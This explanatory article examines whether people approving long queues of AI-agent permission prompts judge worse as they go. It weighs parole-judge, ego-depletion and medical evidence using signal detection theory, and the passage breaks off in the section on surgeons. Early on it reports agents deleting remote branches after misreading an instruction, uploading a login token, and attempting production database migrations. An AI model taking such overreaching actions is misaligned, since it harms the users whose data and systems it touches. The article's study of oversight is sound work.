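# Decision quality across long queues of batched approvals

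## What would it mean for judgment to get worse along a queue?

AI agents are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks on a computer by editing files, running commands and calling outside services. Some of these actions can do damage, so most agent products stop at certain points and ask a person for permission. Someone who supervises a busy agent may answer dozens of requests in one sitting. Many developers and researchers suspect that the later answers are worse than the early ones, citing older findings about judges, doctors, people who watch screens for rare signals, and software engineers who review code.

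Suppose a coding agent has worked on a company's software for an afternoon and 60 requests are waiting for approval. Fifty-nine are harmless, such as running the tests, editing a configuration file, or installing a package that the project already lists. Request 47 would delete branches (parallel versions of the code) from the shared server, because the agent interpreted "clean up old branches" more broadly than the user meant. Real agents have made this sort of mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes safeguards in the company's coding agent, lists past incidents in which agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations on a production database.

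The reviewer works from request 1 to request 60. If she is less likely to stop the deletion at place 47 than she would have been at place 3, her decisions show a position effect, which is a change in decisions caused by an item's place in the sequence rather than its content.

### Prompts, queues and batches

A permission prompt is a request an AI agent makes, while it works, to carry out one action. What triggers a prompt depends on the product and its settings. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent in Claude Code's Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Other products ask only when an action would leave a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) or matches a list of dangerous patterns. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems and found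 that 15 ask for approval at runtime, mostly for one command or call at a time. It reports that a single instruction, such as reorganising a login module, can trigger dozens of prompts. Some products have since reduced the number. By default, interactive Claude Code sessions now allow routine actions under fixed rules and send riskier ones to a second model for review. Users who want to decide on those riskier actions themselves have to switch to another mode, such as Manual.

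An approval queue is a series of requests that one person must approve or reject one after another. The requests may arrive one at a time through an afternoon, with other work in between. A batch is a set of requests held and then shown to the reviewer together.

Both forms exist in current software. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes a batched mode in which the agent pauses once per model turn and lists every call that needs review, and the reviewer returns her decisions in the same order. In the per-call mode, each call raises a separate request with its own identifier, and the request stays pending until someone answers it. A large backlog also requires an agent that does not wait for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes such a design, in which the agent receives an identifier for the pending approval and turns to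 other tasks, and the suspended action resumes once someone approves it. An agent that works this way can accumulate 60 open requests.

Reviewing a batch is different from reviewing a stream of single prompts. The reviewer can see how many requests remain, compare them, and notice that six of them involve the same file. But she decides on all of them before any has run, so she can't see what one action did before deciding on the next, as she often can with single prompts.

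Batches and open queues can also cause errors unrelated to judgment. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that if software keeps only one slot for the "current request", a reviewer's answer can be applied to a request they never saw. Anyone measuring reviewers' judgment has to rule out such errors first.

### Many decisions, much time or large items

A queue can be long because it holds many decisions, because it takes a lot of time, or because each item is large. These can vary separately. Sixty requests take ten minutes at ten seconds each, and two hours at two minutes each. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If the same 60 requests are spread over a working day, the reviewer handles them in short spells with other work in between.

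The amount of checking a request needs can be hard to judge from the screen. A 400-line change will clearly take a while to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the opposite case, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. This two-word command looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

The distinction matters because research on judges tends to count cases, research on watchkeeping counts minutes, and research on code review counts lines, and each measure points to a different remedy. If judgment worsens with the number of decisions, a cap on the batch would help. If it worsens with time, breaks might be enough. If it worsens with the size of each request, sixty small requests could be safer than five big ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that passes five actions a day to its human reviewer with one that passes five hundred,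 and argues that the busier guard can be less safe because every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The paper assumes that the harm comes entirely from the number of requests. Its results come from a model run on scored data, without human reviewers working through a queue.

Becoming less careful over months is also different from becoming less careful along a queue. In the survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Someone can change in this way and still be as careful at request 60 as at request 1 on any given day. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. They list as a hypothesis for future studies that scrutiny drops as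 requests accumulate within a session.

### Why the approval rate is a poor guide

The share of requests a reviewer approves is easy to record, but it is a poor measure of her accuracy. In the queue of 60, a perfect reviewer refuses only the deletion and approves the other 59 requests, or 98.3%. A reviewer who approves the deletion and refuses one harmless test run also approves 59. Someone who approves everything unread scores 100%, less than two points higher. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97%, but that figure alone is not enough to distinguish between these three kinds of reviewer.

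A trend in the approval rate doesn't by itself show whether judgment is getting worse. If approvals rise from 90% over the first twenty requests to 97% over the last twenty, the reviewer may have stopped reading. She may equally have learned the project and stopped refusing harmless commands that had looked odd at first, or the agent may have finished its risky work early. If the rate falls, she may be more alert, or she may be tired and refusing because it feels safer. The agent may also have started deploying software, where more of its requests should be refused.

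*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations track the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time spent per item, and rates of escalation and override. All of these can change while accuracy stays the same. It also recommends tracking the seeded-error detection rate, the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch. This rate does bear on accuracy, because whoever inserted the errors knows which items were bad. A planted test item in an approval queue works the same way. It is a request known to be bad, put into the queue to measure the catch rate and never carried out.

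### Sensitivity and criterion

Two rates describe a reviewer's decisions once we know which requests should be rejected. The catch rate is the share of those requests that she rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable requests that she rejects. Neither is much use alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory combines the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) presents it as a tool for any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimuli apart, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs of AI systems. In a queue, the theory assumes that every request arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful requests arouse more on average than harmless ones, but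 the two ranges overlap because some harmless requests look alarming and some harmful ones look ordinary. The reviewer rejects any request that arouses more suspicion than her cut-off.

Two numbers then summarise her. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for harmful and for harmless requests, in standard deviations. It measures how well she tells bad requests from good ones, whatever her strictness. The criterion, c, is how much suspicion she needs before she rejects, and a higher c means that she lets more through. The formulas are

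d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

If a fresh reviewer catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones, her z-values are 0.84 and −1.28, and d′ is about 2.12. Late in the queue, her catch rate is down to 60%. Whether her judgment has got worse depends on how many harmless requests she now refuses. If she still refuses 10%, d′ has fallen to about 1.53. If she refuses only about 3%, d′ is still about 2.12 and only her criterion has moved. The last column of the table gives the expected approval rate for a queue of 60 with one harmful request.

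| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 88.8% |
| Late, less sensitive | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 89.2% |
| Late, more lenient | 60% | about 3% | 2.12 | 0.81 | 96.0% |

The approval rate is misleading here in an awkward direction. It hardly moves when the reviewer loses some of her ability to tell good from bad, and it jumps when she has lost none. (The criterion rises in the middle row too, although her cut-off has not moved. The formula measures c from the midpoint between the two averages, and that midpoint slides down as they draw together.)

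Both late reviewers are equally bad for the owner of the shared server, since each lets through 40% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the fresh reviewer. The lenient reviewer could catch 80% of harmful requests again by becoming stricter, and she would refuse only 6 of the 59 harmless requests, as she did when fresh. The less sensitive reviewer would have to refuse about 24% of harmless requests, or 14 of the 59, to reach the same catch rate.

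Greater leniency may not be a mistake. With 59 harmless requests to every harmful one, the best cut-off depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a wrong refusal. The fresh reviewer's cut-off is best if a missed harm is about 37 times as bad, and the lenient reviewer's is best if it is about 11 times as bad. The lenient cut-off is probably fine when the possible harm is a deleted scratch file, but it is too lenient when a production database is at risk.

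People also shift their criterion according to how often they meet something bad. *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake identity documents, compared groups that saw low, medium and high shares of mismatched documents. It found no measurable difference in sensitivity between the groups, but the group that saw the fewest mismatches was the most lenient.

These measurements take a lot of data. With one harmful request per queue, the catch rate is either 0% or 100%, and z is infinite at both. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count before computing the rates, which turns a single catch into 75% and a single miss into 25%. One click therefore moves d′ by 1.35, more than twice the gap between the fresh and the less sensitive reviewer above. Distinguishing an 80% catch rate from a 60% one takes about 80 harmful requests early in queues and another 80 late in queues, by a standard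 power calculation with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. False alarms are much easier to measure because harmless requests are plentiful, but studies often leave them out. Anthropic reported catch rates for early and late prompts from its experiment with paid testers, but not the matching false alarm rates.

### What could cause a position effect

People usually suspect fatigue first, thinking that after many decisions the reviewer tires and starts to choose worse or easier options. Psychologists call this claimed shift decision fatigue. Her attention may instead lapse because she rarely sees a bad request and her mind wanders. Another possible explanation is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, such as a prompt that has looked the same fifty times. She may also deliberately put in less effort because she has decided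 that the fiftieth check is not worth the time. Finally, the requests late in the queue may be different from the earlier ones, as when an agent reads files first and deploys software at the end.

Writers on AI agents often group several of these under the term "approval fatigue". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term to users who habituate to confirmation prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links it to decision fatigue. The practitioners who spoke to Salerno and colleagues described clicking through familiar prompts, giving up because there were too many to read, and skipping review to meet a deadline, and only some of that is ordinary tiredness.

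The measures d′ and c also cannot identify the cause of a decline on their own. If the fresh reviewer from the table began to approve one request in four without reading it and judged the rest exactly as well as before, her catch rate would fall to 60% and her false alarm rate to 7.5%. The formulas would then give a d′ of 1.69 and a c of 0.59, which looks like a moderate loss of sensitivity with some added leniency, even though she can still tell good requests from bad as well as ever when she reads them. The numbers would be the same whether she skipped those requests out of boredom, habit or calculation, so an experimenter needs other evidence, such as reading times or the effect of a bonus for each catch.

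A changed mix of requests produces a curve that looks like a position effect when there is none. This problem is easier to deal with, because the same request can be randomly assigned to place 5 for some reviewers and place 55 for others. Nobody randomized the order of cases this way for the parole rulings that made decision fatigue famous.

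## Did parole judges grow harsher as a session wore on?

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 parole decisions made by eight judges in Israel over 50 days. The judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session. That rate fell towards zero as the session went on, returned to about 65% after a food break, then fell again. If approval queues worked the same way, the outcome of a request would depend largely on how recently the reviewer had stopped to eat.

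### Three sessions a day

The judges sat on two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests, and a criminologist and a social worker advised them. They heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and a lunch split the day into three sessions. The judges chose when to take these breaks, which together averaged a little over an hour and a half.

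Overall, the judges turned down 64.2% of requests. Nearly half of these refusals were postponements, typically of about a month. Danziger and colleagues counted them as refusals because the prisoner stayed in prison either way.

To check whether the late cases were simply weaker, the researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of a case's place in the session while holding constant the severity of the crime, the months served, earlier prison terms, whether a rehabilitation programme was available, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and each judge's general leniency. Cases heard early still had an advantage, which also appears in direct comparisons of similar prisoners. Among men who had a rehabilitation programme and no earlier prison terms, between 52% and 63% succeeded in the first three places of a session, depending on how long they had served. In the last three places, between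 9% and 27% did, although some of these groups had fewer than 20 prisoners.

Judges who had already granted many requests were more likely to grant the next one. This counts against another possible explanation, that judges worked to a daily quota of favourable rulings and turned strict once they had filled it.

Danziger and colleagues preferred to explain the pattern by mental depletion, the idea that repeated decisions use up a limited mental resource. They argued that refusing is easier, because favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and filled about 90 words, while unfavourable ones took 5.21 minutes and filled about 47. A depleted judge might therefore drift towards refusal, which leaves everything as it was. They offered this as speculation. They did not measure the judges' mood or directly measure their mental resources, and because every break included a meal, they couldn't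 separate the effect of food from that of rest.

The size of the effect has raised suspicion. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) converts a fall from 65% to 5% into an effect size of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. Laboratory experiments on depletion find small effects at best, and a replication across 23 laboratories found one of 0.04 standard deviations. Tiredness in a courtroom may well be stronger than anything a laboratory can produce in half an hour, but a gap this wide is a good reason to look for other causes.

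### Who came last

The argument that judges grew harsher depends on the order of the cases. If prisoners with poor prospects tended to come up late in each session, approvals would fall even if the judge never tired.

Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to think that stronger cases had not been placed after breaks. With rare exceptions, a case's place depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited where they could not follow the proceedings, so they could not learn that prisoners fared better after a break. The judges saw each file only when the prisoner came before them, so they could not time their breaks around the cases to come. In surveys, none of 23 lawyers mentioned a case's position as an influence on rulings, and none of 16 board members recognised the true pattern when the researchers described it. The recorded facts about the prisoners also hardly varied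 with position.

In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judicial decisions at Cornell, said the result was too neat to be plausible. He suspected that the judges had ordered their cases and the researchers hadn't noticed. Levav answered that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary.

Later that year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disputed this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They examined the original data, added 227 decisions from 12 further hearing days, and interviewed hearing participants, including three lawyers and a judge. The interviewees said that a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last within each session. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35%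 for prisoners with lawyers. This order would make the success rate fall within each session and rise after each break, the pattern Danziger and colleagues had attributed to depletion and recovery.

But lawyers alone can't account for a fall of 65 points. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the rate would fall only from 35% to 15%, based on the success rates that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard give. They also objected to counting postponements as refusals. Without postponements, the share of favourable rulings still fell, but from 75% to 42% rather than to almost nothing.

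Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they took legal representation into account. As Glöckner points out, they did not report whether it was still as steep.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, a discussion paper by Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the original authors, analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests from the same setting in 2005, 2006 and 2008. It excluded postponements and cases that the two sides had settled in advance. The parole rate again fell as the session went on, but by less, from about 60% to about 30%. With controls, each further place in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten places.

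These data support the critics on one point. Prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, and the first three cases after a break were 17 percentage points more likely than the rest to involve one. Among otherwise similar prisoners, those with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two figures gives a difference of about 3 points in the chance of parole, which is what a prisoner would lose by moving back two places in the queue. Meier and colleagues also found a sizeable decline in parole rates both for prisoners with lawyers and for those without, and controlling for the prison of origin hardly changed the estimate.

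Lawyers explain some of the pattern, but probably not much of it. It is harder to tell whether the order of cases was otherwise random, partly because accounts differ. According to the 2011 paper, the order depended on when the lawyers arrived, but only about 40% of the prisoners in the newer data had a lawyer. The people Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed said cases were ordered by prison and by whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the Prison Service had set the order at random, but traffic then delayed some vans and lawyers.

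Meier and colleagues compared prisoners heard early and late in a session on 12 characteristics and found that only the presence of a lawyer differed clearly. They estimate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole decline. But judges must also consider things that the data do not include, such as pending indictments and an expert's opinion of the prisoner's behaviour, and nobody knows how those were spread over the session.

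### A judge with one eye on the clock

Glöckner showed that approvals could fall over a session even if cases came in random order and the judge decided every one correctly. He started from the observation that favourable rulings take longer.

He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling, as in the original data. Favourable cases took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes in both groups. The simulated judge worked in 60-minute sessions. If the next case would have run past the limit, she took her break and began the next session with that case.

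If 5 minutes remain before the break, only 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Out of every 100 cases that might come next, 36 are favourable, of which about 4 fit, and 64 are unfavourable, of which about 29 fit. The judge therefore hears about 34 of the 100 before her break, and only 13% of those are favourable. The others wait until after lunch. The table applies the same calculation to other amounts of remaining time.

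| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | nearly all | nearly all | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The effect is negligible with ten minutes left, but it can influence more than the last position or two on a graph of rulings by position. The graph averages over sessions of different lengths, some ending after seven cases and some after thirteen. A session reaches a thirteenth case only if its cases average less than 4.6 minutes each, which happens mostly when few of them are favourable. The late positions on the graph therefore come from an unusual set of sessions, and they fall close to the break in those sessions.

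The same mechanism raises the rate of favourable rulings for the first case after a break. A long case is more likely than a short one to straddle the time limit, and the case that straddles it opens the next session. Of 100 cases, the 36 favourable ones take about 265 minutes in total and the 64 unfavourable ones about 333, so a limit that falls at a random moment lands inside a favourable case 44% of the time. In Glöckner's simulation, the favourable rate starts at about 45%, above the 36% average, and ends near zero, although the judge's standards never change.

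Leaving out the end of each session makes the artefact larger. Danziger and colleagues drew their original graph from the first 95% of the data in each session, because few sessions were long enough to have cases in the latest positions. When Glöckner also dropped the last 5% of rulings from his simulated sessions, the fall became steeper.

The weak point is that the simulated judge has to know roughly how long the next case will take, whereas the real judges received each file only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner suggests that they could have guessed from the amount of paper, the presence of a lawyer or hints from the staff. He concedes that this is a fairly strong assumption, and he also simulated a judge without foresight, who starts every case and takes her break after the one that runs over.

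If the judge does not anticipate how long the next case will take, the artefact disappears as long as the data are complete. Whether she reaches a tenth case depends on how long the first nine took, not on the tenth itself, so a case at any position in the session has the same 36% chance of a favourable ruling. But the case that runs over is more often favourable than average and is always the last of its session, so cutting off the last 5% of rulings tends to remove it. In a simulation that also included a slight correlation between neighbouring rulings, this cut made favourable rulings appear to fall by about 15% over a session, far less than when the judge anticipated case lengths.

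Glöckner estimates that clock-watching could account for a drop of 15% to 45%, depending on how much the judges could foresee. Clock-watching doesn't easily explain why the approval rate started as high as 65%, particularly in the first session of the day, since a judge is unlikely to hold a long case over until the next morning. It also doesn't easily explain why approvals fell with the minutes since the last break as well as with the number of cases.

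Meier and colleagues used their newer rulings to test whether judges pushed long cases past the break. If they did, cases at the start of a session should be longer than those at the end, and they were not. Dropping the last five minutes of every session left the decline about as steep. Dropping the first three or the last three cases made it smaller, but it remained. Clock-watching is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in these data. It may still have exaggerated the drop in the 2011 graph, whose most dramatic part rests on few cases. Danziger and colleagues say in their supplement that the drop is about 45 points, not 65, in the first 80% of cases in each session.

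### Is granting parole what tires a judge?

Even if the cases came in random order, the decline could be a real effect of position without being caused by depletion. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, obtained the original data and checked a prediction that the earlier debate had overlooked.

According to the theory, a decision that changes the status quo, such as granting parole, needs more justification and so uses more mental resources than a refusal, which leaves the status quo in place. A judge who has just granted three requests should therefore be more depleted than one who has just refused three, and so less likely to grant the next.

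Daljord and colleagues found that the odds of parole fell less after a grant than after a refusal. In their main regression, each further case in a session lowered the odds by about a third, but each earlier grant in that session raised them by about 43%. The next prisoner's odds were therefore only about 6% lower after a grant, compared with about 34% lower after a refusal. This is strange if deciding cases wears judges down, because grants take longer and need more writing.

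This result could have other causes. Some judges may grow harsher faster than others, and in a regression that treats them all alike, this can look like an effect of earlier grants. When Daljord and colleagues let each judge follow a separate pattern, the effect of earlier grants shrank by about half. It was still clearly positive for two of the eight judges. One judge could be said to fit all the predictions of the theory, and there was too little data to say much about the other five. Runs of similar rulings would also appear if similar cases were heard consecutively, as they would be if the boards heard cases one prison at a time. Daljord and colleagues assumed a random order and couldn't test this directly, so their result counts against either depletion or the random order, and the original interpretation depends on both.

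They do not rule out fatigue in a looser sense. Hearing any case may be tiring, whatever the outcome, and a tired judge may rely more on first impressions. But they note that first impressions could just as well favour the prisoner, which would make a tired judge more lenient. A theory that allows rulings to become either harsher or more lenient is hard to test with data on rulings alone.

### Judges in other courts

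Rachlinski had said he wanted to see something similar in another group of judges. The largest attempt so far, *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), covers 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges in a large American city between 2010 and 2015. At an arraignment, the first hearing after an arrest, the judge either releases the defendant until the next court date or imposes a restriction, usually bail. Few defendants in this court could pay even a modest bail on the spot, so judges who set bail were usually sending the defendant to jail.

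This court differs from the Israeli boards in useful ways. Meal breaks came at fixed times, so judges had little chance to end a session early to avoid a long case. Defendants appeared roughly in the order of their arrest. That order isn't random, but the researchers could adjust for many recorded facts about each defendant and charge.

Most of the apparent fatigue effect came from changes in the kinds of cases that judges heard at different hours. Before adjusting for this, the share of defendants released fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning, and by almost 10 points at the start of the evening shift. After adjustment, it fell by about 6 points both between 10am and 1pm and between 6pm and 9:15pm. It did not fall in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

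Nor did the meal make a difference. In the half hour after lunch judges released defendants at almost the same rate as in the half hour before, with a difference of 0.5 points and a margin of error of about 3 points either way. An effect anywhere near the size of the Israeli one would have been unmistakable. (Judges sometimes worked through dinner, so the comparison around that break tells us less.)

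Shroff and Vamvourellis also considered that a tired judge might find it easiest to do what the prosecutor asks. They compared requests and decisions in 39,157 of the cases and found that judges agreed with prosecutors about equally often throughout a session.

Arraignments may be too routine to tire judges. The researchers did not directly measure how demanding the decisions were, and some earlier work suggests that judges decide bail largely on a single cue. The results therefore can't rule out an effect on harder decisions. The researchers also recorded the hour of each hearing but not how many cases the judge had already decided, which matters if the number of decisions is what tires people. Over a session of three or four hours, though, the number of cases decided must rise with the time.

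Smaller studies have mixed results. Torres and Williams (2022) studied 284 bail cases in New Jersey. According to Shroff and Vamvourellis, the study found some evidence that fatigue affected bail amounts and how much judges engaged with defendants, but none that it changed how often judges departed from the prosecutor's recommendation. In Arkansas traffic courts, Hemrajani and Hobert (2024) found an effect in arraignments but not in trials.

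Asylum judges show the reverse pattern. They decide up to five cases a day, and were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants, according to a 2019 study by Plonsky and colleagues cited by Meier and colleagues. One possible reason is that judges compare each case with the one before. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. Daljord and colleagues note that this fits the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely to come next. Such an effect depends on the preceding case, so it would appear from the second case of the morning, well before judges tire.

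### Stricter, or less accurate?

Favourable rulings probably became rarer during a session in the Israeli courts, with a drop closer to 14 percentage points over ten cases than to 65. The remaining doubt concerns information missing from the files. In the American court, the comparable drop was 6 points over about three hours, and it occurred in only half of the sessions. None of these researchers had an independent record of which rulings were right, so even a definite decline in favourable rulings would not show that the judges' judgment had got worse.

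As with a trend in approvals, a fall in favourable rulings could mean that a judge has become stricter or that she has become less accurate. Suppose that half of all prisoners are suitable for parole, and that a fresh judge releases 90% of the suitable ones and 30% of the unsuitable ones, or 60% overall. Late in the session she releases only 30% overall, roughly as in the newer Israeli data. If she has only become stricter, her d′, which measures how well she tells the two groups apart, is still about 1.8. If she refuses every second request without considering it and judges the rest as before, her d′ falls to about 0.9. Most of these studies measured only the overall share of favourable rulings, which is the same in both cases.

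Meier and colleagues come closest to checking whether the decisions were right, because they know which prisoners had returned to prison by 2013. About 42% had. For each place later in the session, a prisoner's chance of parole was 1.38 percentage points lower and the chance of return was 0.9 points higher. If a prisoner's place affected reoffending only through the parole decision, dividing the second figure by the first implies that release lowered the chance of return by 64 points for prisoners whose cases could have gone either way. By that standard, the extra refusals late in a session were serious mistakes.

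The estimated 64-point reduction is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 13 points to more than 100, and it is hard to believe when only 42% of all prisoners return. A simple comparison of similar prisoners who did and did not get parole gives a reduction of 12 points. Prisoners heard late in a session may also have been worse risks in ways the researchers could not see. That would explain, without judges tiring, why they received parole less often and reoffended more often, and the judges would have been right to refuse more of them. Meier and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, mainly that early and late prisoners were similar on paper. Even if they are right, their result concerns the harm done by refusing borderline prisoners, and doesn't show whether judges could still identify the suitable ones at the end of a session.

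If the parole effect carries over to people who supervise AI agents, its direction is uncertain. For a parole judge, refusing is the easy answer because it leaves the prisoner where he is and takes fewer words to justify. For a supervisor, approving is usually easier because a refusal interrupts the work. If fatigue pushes people towards the easier answer, tired judges would refuse more deserving requests and tired supervisors would approve more harmful ones. If it pushes people towards strictness, tired supervisors would catch more harmful requests. The parole data can't separate these possibilities, because refusing was both the easy choice and the strict one for those judges.

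The judges also heard about five cases a day in which the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had already agreed on an outcome and the judge only had to confirm it. These cases most resembled an approval queue, but Danziger and colleagues excluded them because they involved no real choice between the two sides. The judges approved every one, regardless of when it came up in the session.

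## Does making many decisions wear down judgment in other professions?

Researchers have looked for decision fatigue in surgeons, nurses, family doctors and bank staff as well as in judges. Many started from a psychological theory about willpower that is now in doubt.

### From willpower to decisions

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term in 1998 (Englert and Bertrams, 2021, *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*). Psychologists often compare the resource to a muscle that tires with exercise. In a typical experiment, one group first does a task that takes self-control, such as naming the ink colour of words that spell out other colours, while another group does an easier version. Both groups then do a different task that also takes self-control. If the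 first group does worse on it, the researchers conclude that the earlier task used up some of the resource.

Decision fatigue extends this idea to choices, as Danziger and colleagues did when they suggested that repeated rulings deplete a judge.

Early experiments seemed to support the theory. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that their meta-analysis of published experiments found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a random member of the depleted group does worse than a random member of the other group about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. But another team found signs that small studies with striking results had inflated the average, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

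*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reported the same experiment run by 23 laboratories on a total of 2,141 people. The estimated effect of depletion was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. At that estimate, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen non-depleted person about 51% of the time. An effect this small makes the fall in parole rulings look suspiciously large.

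Defenders of the theory blamed the task. In the original version, participants got into the habit of crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to override the habit under more complicated rules. Dang (2016) objected in a commentary that the replication used the complicated rules without first building the habit, so it may not have depleted anyone. Discover's *the end of ego depletion theory* reports that Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs also questioned the task and planned their own replication. Its author doubted that they would have complained about a positive result.

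Later tests with other tasks found little more. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was larger among participants who reported more fatigue, but that analysis was exploratory. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) reports a small but statistically significant effect of 0.10 among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. The effect rose to 0.16 once the researchers excluded people who might have been answering at random.

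If ego depletion exists in the laboratory, its effect is probably around a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to notice in a single reviewer. But laboratory tasks are short, and Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, suggest that depletion may set in only after hours of demanding work. That would make working professionals a better test than students in an experiment.

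### Effort as a cost

A reviewer who has not used up any mental resource may still check less, because thinking hard is unpleasant and takes time she could use for something else. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* describes one such theory, in which mental fatigue is a useful signal that she may gain more by turning her attention elsewhere.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, use the economic theory of rational inattention to turn this idea into testable predictions. The theory assumes that information improves decisions but takes effort to acquire, and that people choose how much to acquire by weighing the benefit against the effort. Tiredness increases the effort needed, so a tired person checks less and relies more on her prior beliefs.

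In the standard version of the theory, the probability that she takes a given action follows the formula

P(action | case) = P(action) × e^(v/λ) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all possible actions)

where P(action) is how often she takes that action overall, v is what the action is worth in this particular case, and λ is the cost of information. When λ is small, v dominates and she almost always chooses correctly. When λ is large, e^(v/λ) is close to 1 for every action, so she does what she usually does, whatever the case.

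The table applies the formula to a queue in which one request in 60 is harmful and missing a harmful request is 37 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one. It starts from a cost at which the reviewer catches 88% of harmful requests, then raises that cost.

| Cost of information | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 88% | 14% | 2.25 | 85% |
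| Doubled | 54% | 15% | 1.14 | 84% |
| Tripled | 29% | 10% | 0.71 | 90% |
| Quadrupled | 7% | 3% | 0.43 | 97% |
| 4.5 times | 0% | 0% | none | 100% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured λ for people who supervise agents. They show that a reviewer can lose most of her sensitivity even while responding optimally to a rising λ. When λ first doubles, her approval rate barely changes, but she misses almost half of the harmful requests. Eventually checking is no longer worthwhile, and she approves everything unread.

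The two theories suggest different remedies. If a resource has run out, the reviewer needs rest. Under rational inattention, only the ratio of v to λ matters, so doubling the importance of both kinds of mistake would exactly cancel a doubling in the effort needed to get information. Making requests easier to check would also help. Andersson and colleagues concede that the theory probably exaggerates how consciously people make this trade-off.

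### Surgeons, nurses and family doctors

Persson and colleagues studied 848 appointments with eight surgeons over 133 shifts at a Swedish orthopaedic clinic. The surgeons scheduled an operation for 40.2% of the patients they saw early in a shift and 21.7% of those they saw near the end, according to Linköping University (2019), where the researchers work. The odds of an operation fell by 10.5% with each further appointment (95% interval about 5% to 16%), according to the study's abstract, quoted in Healthcare Economist.

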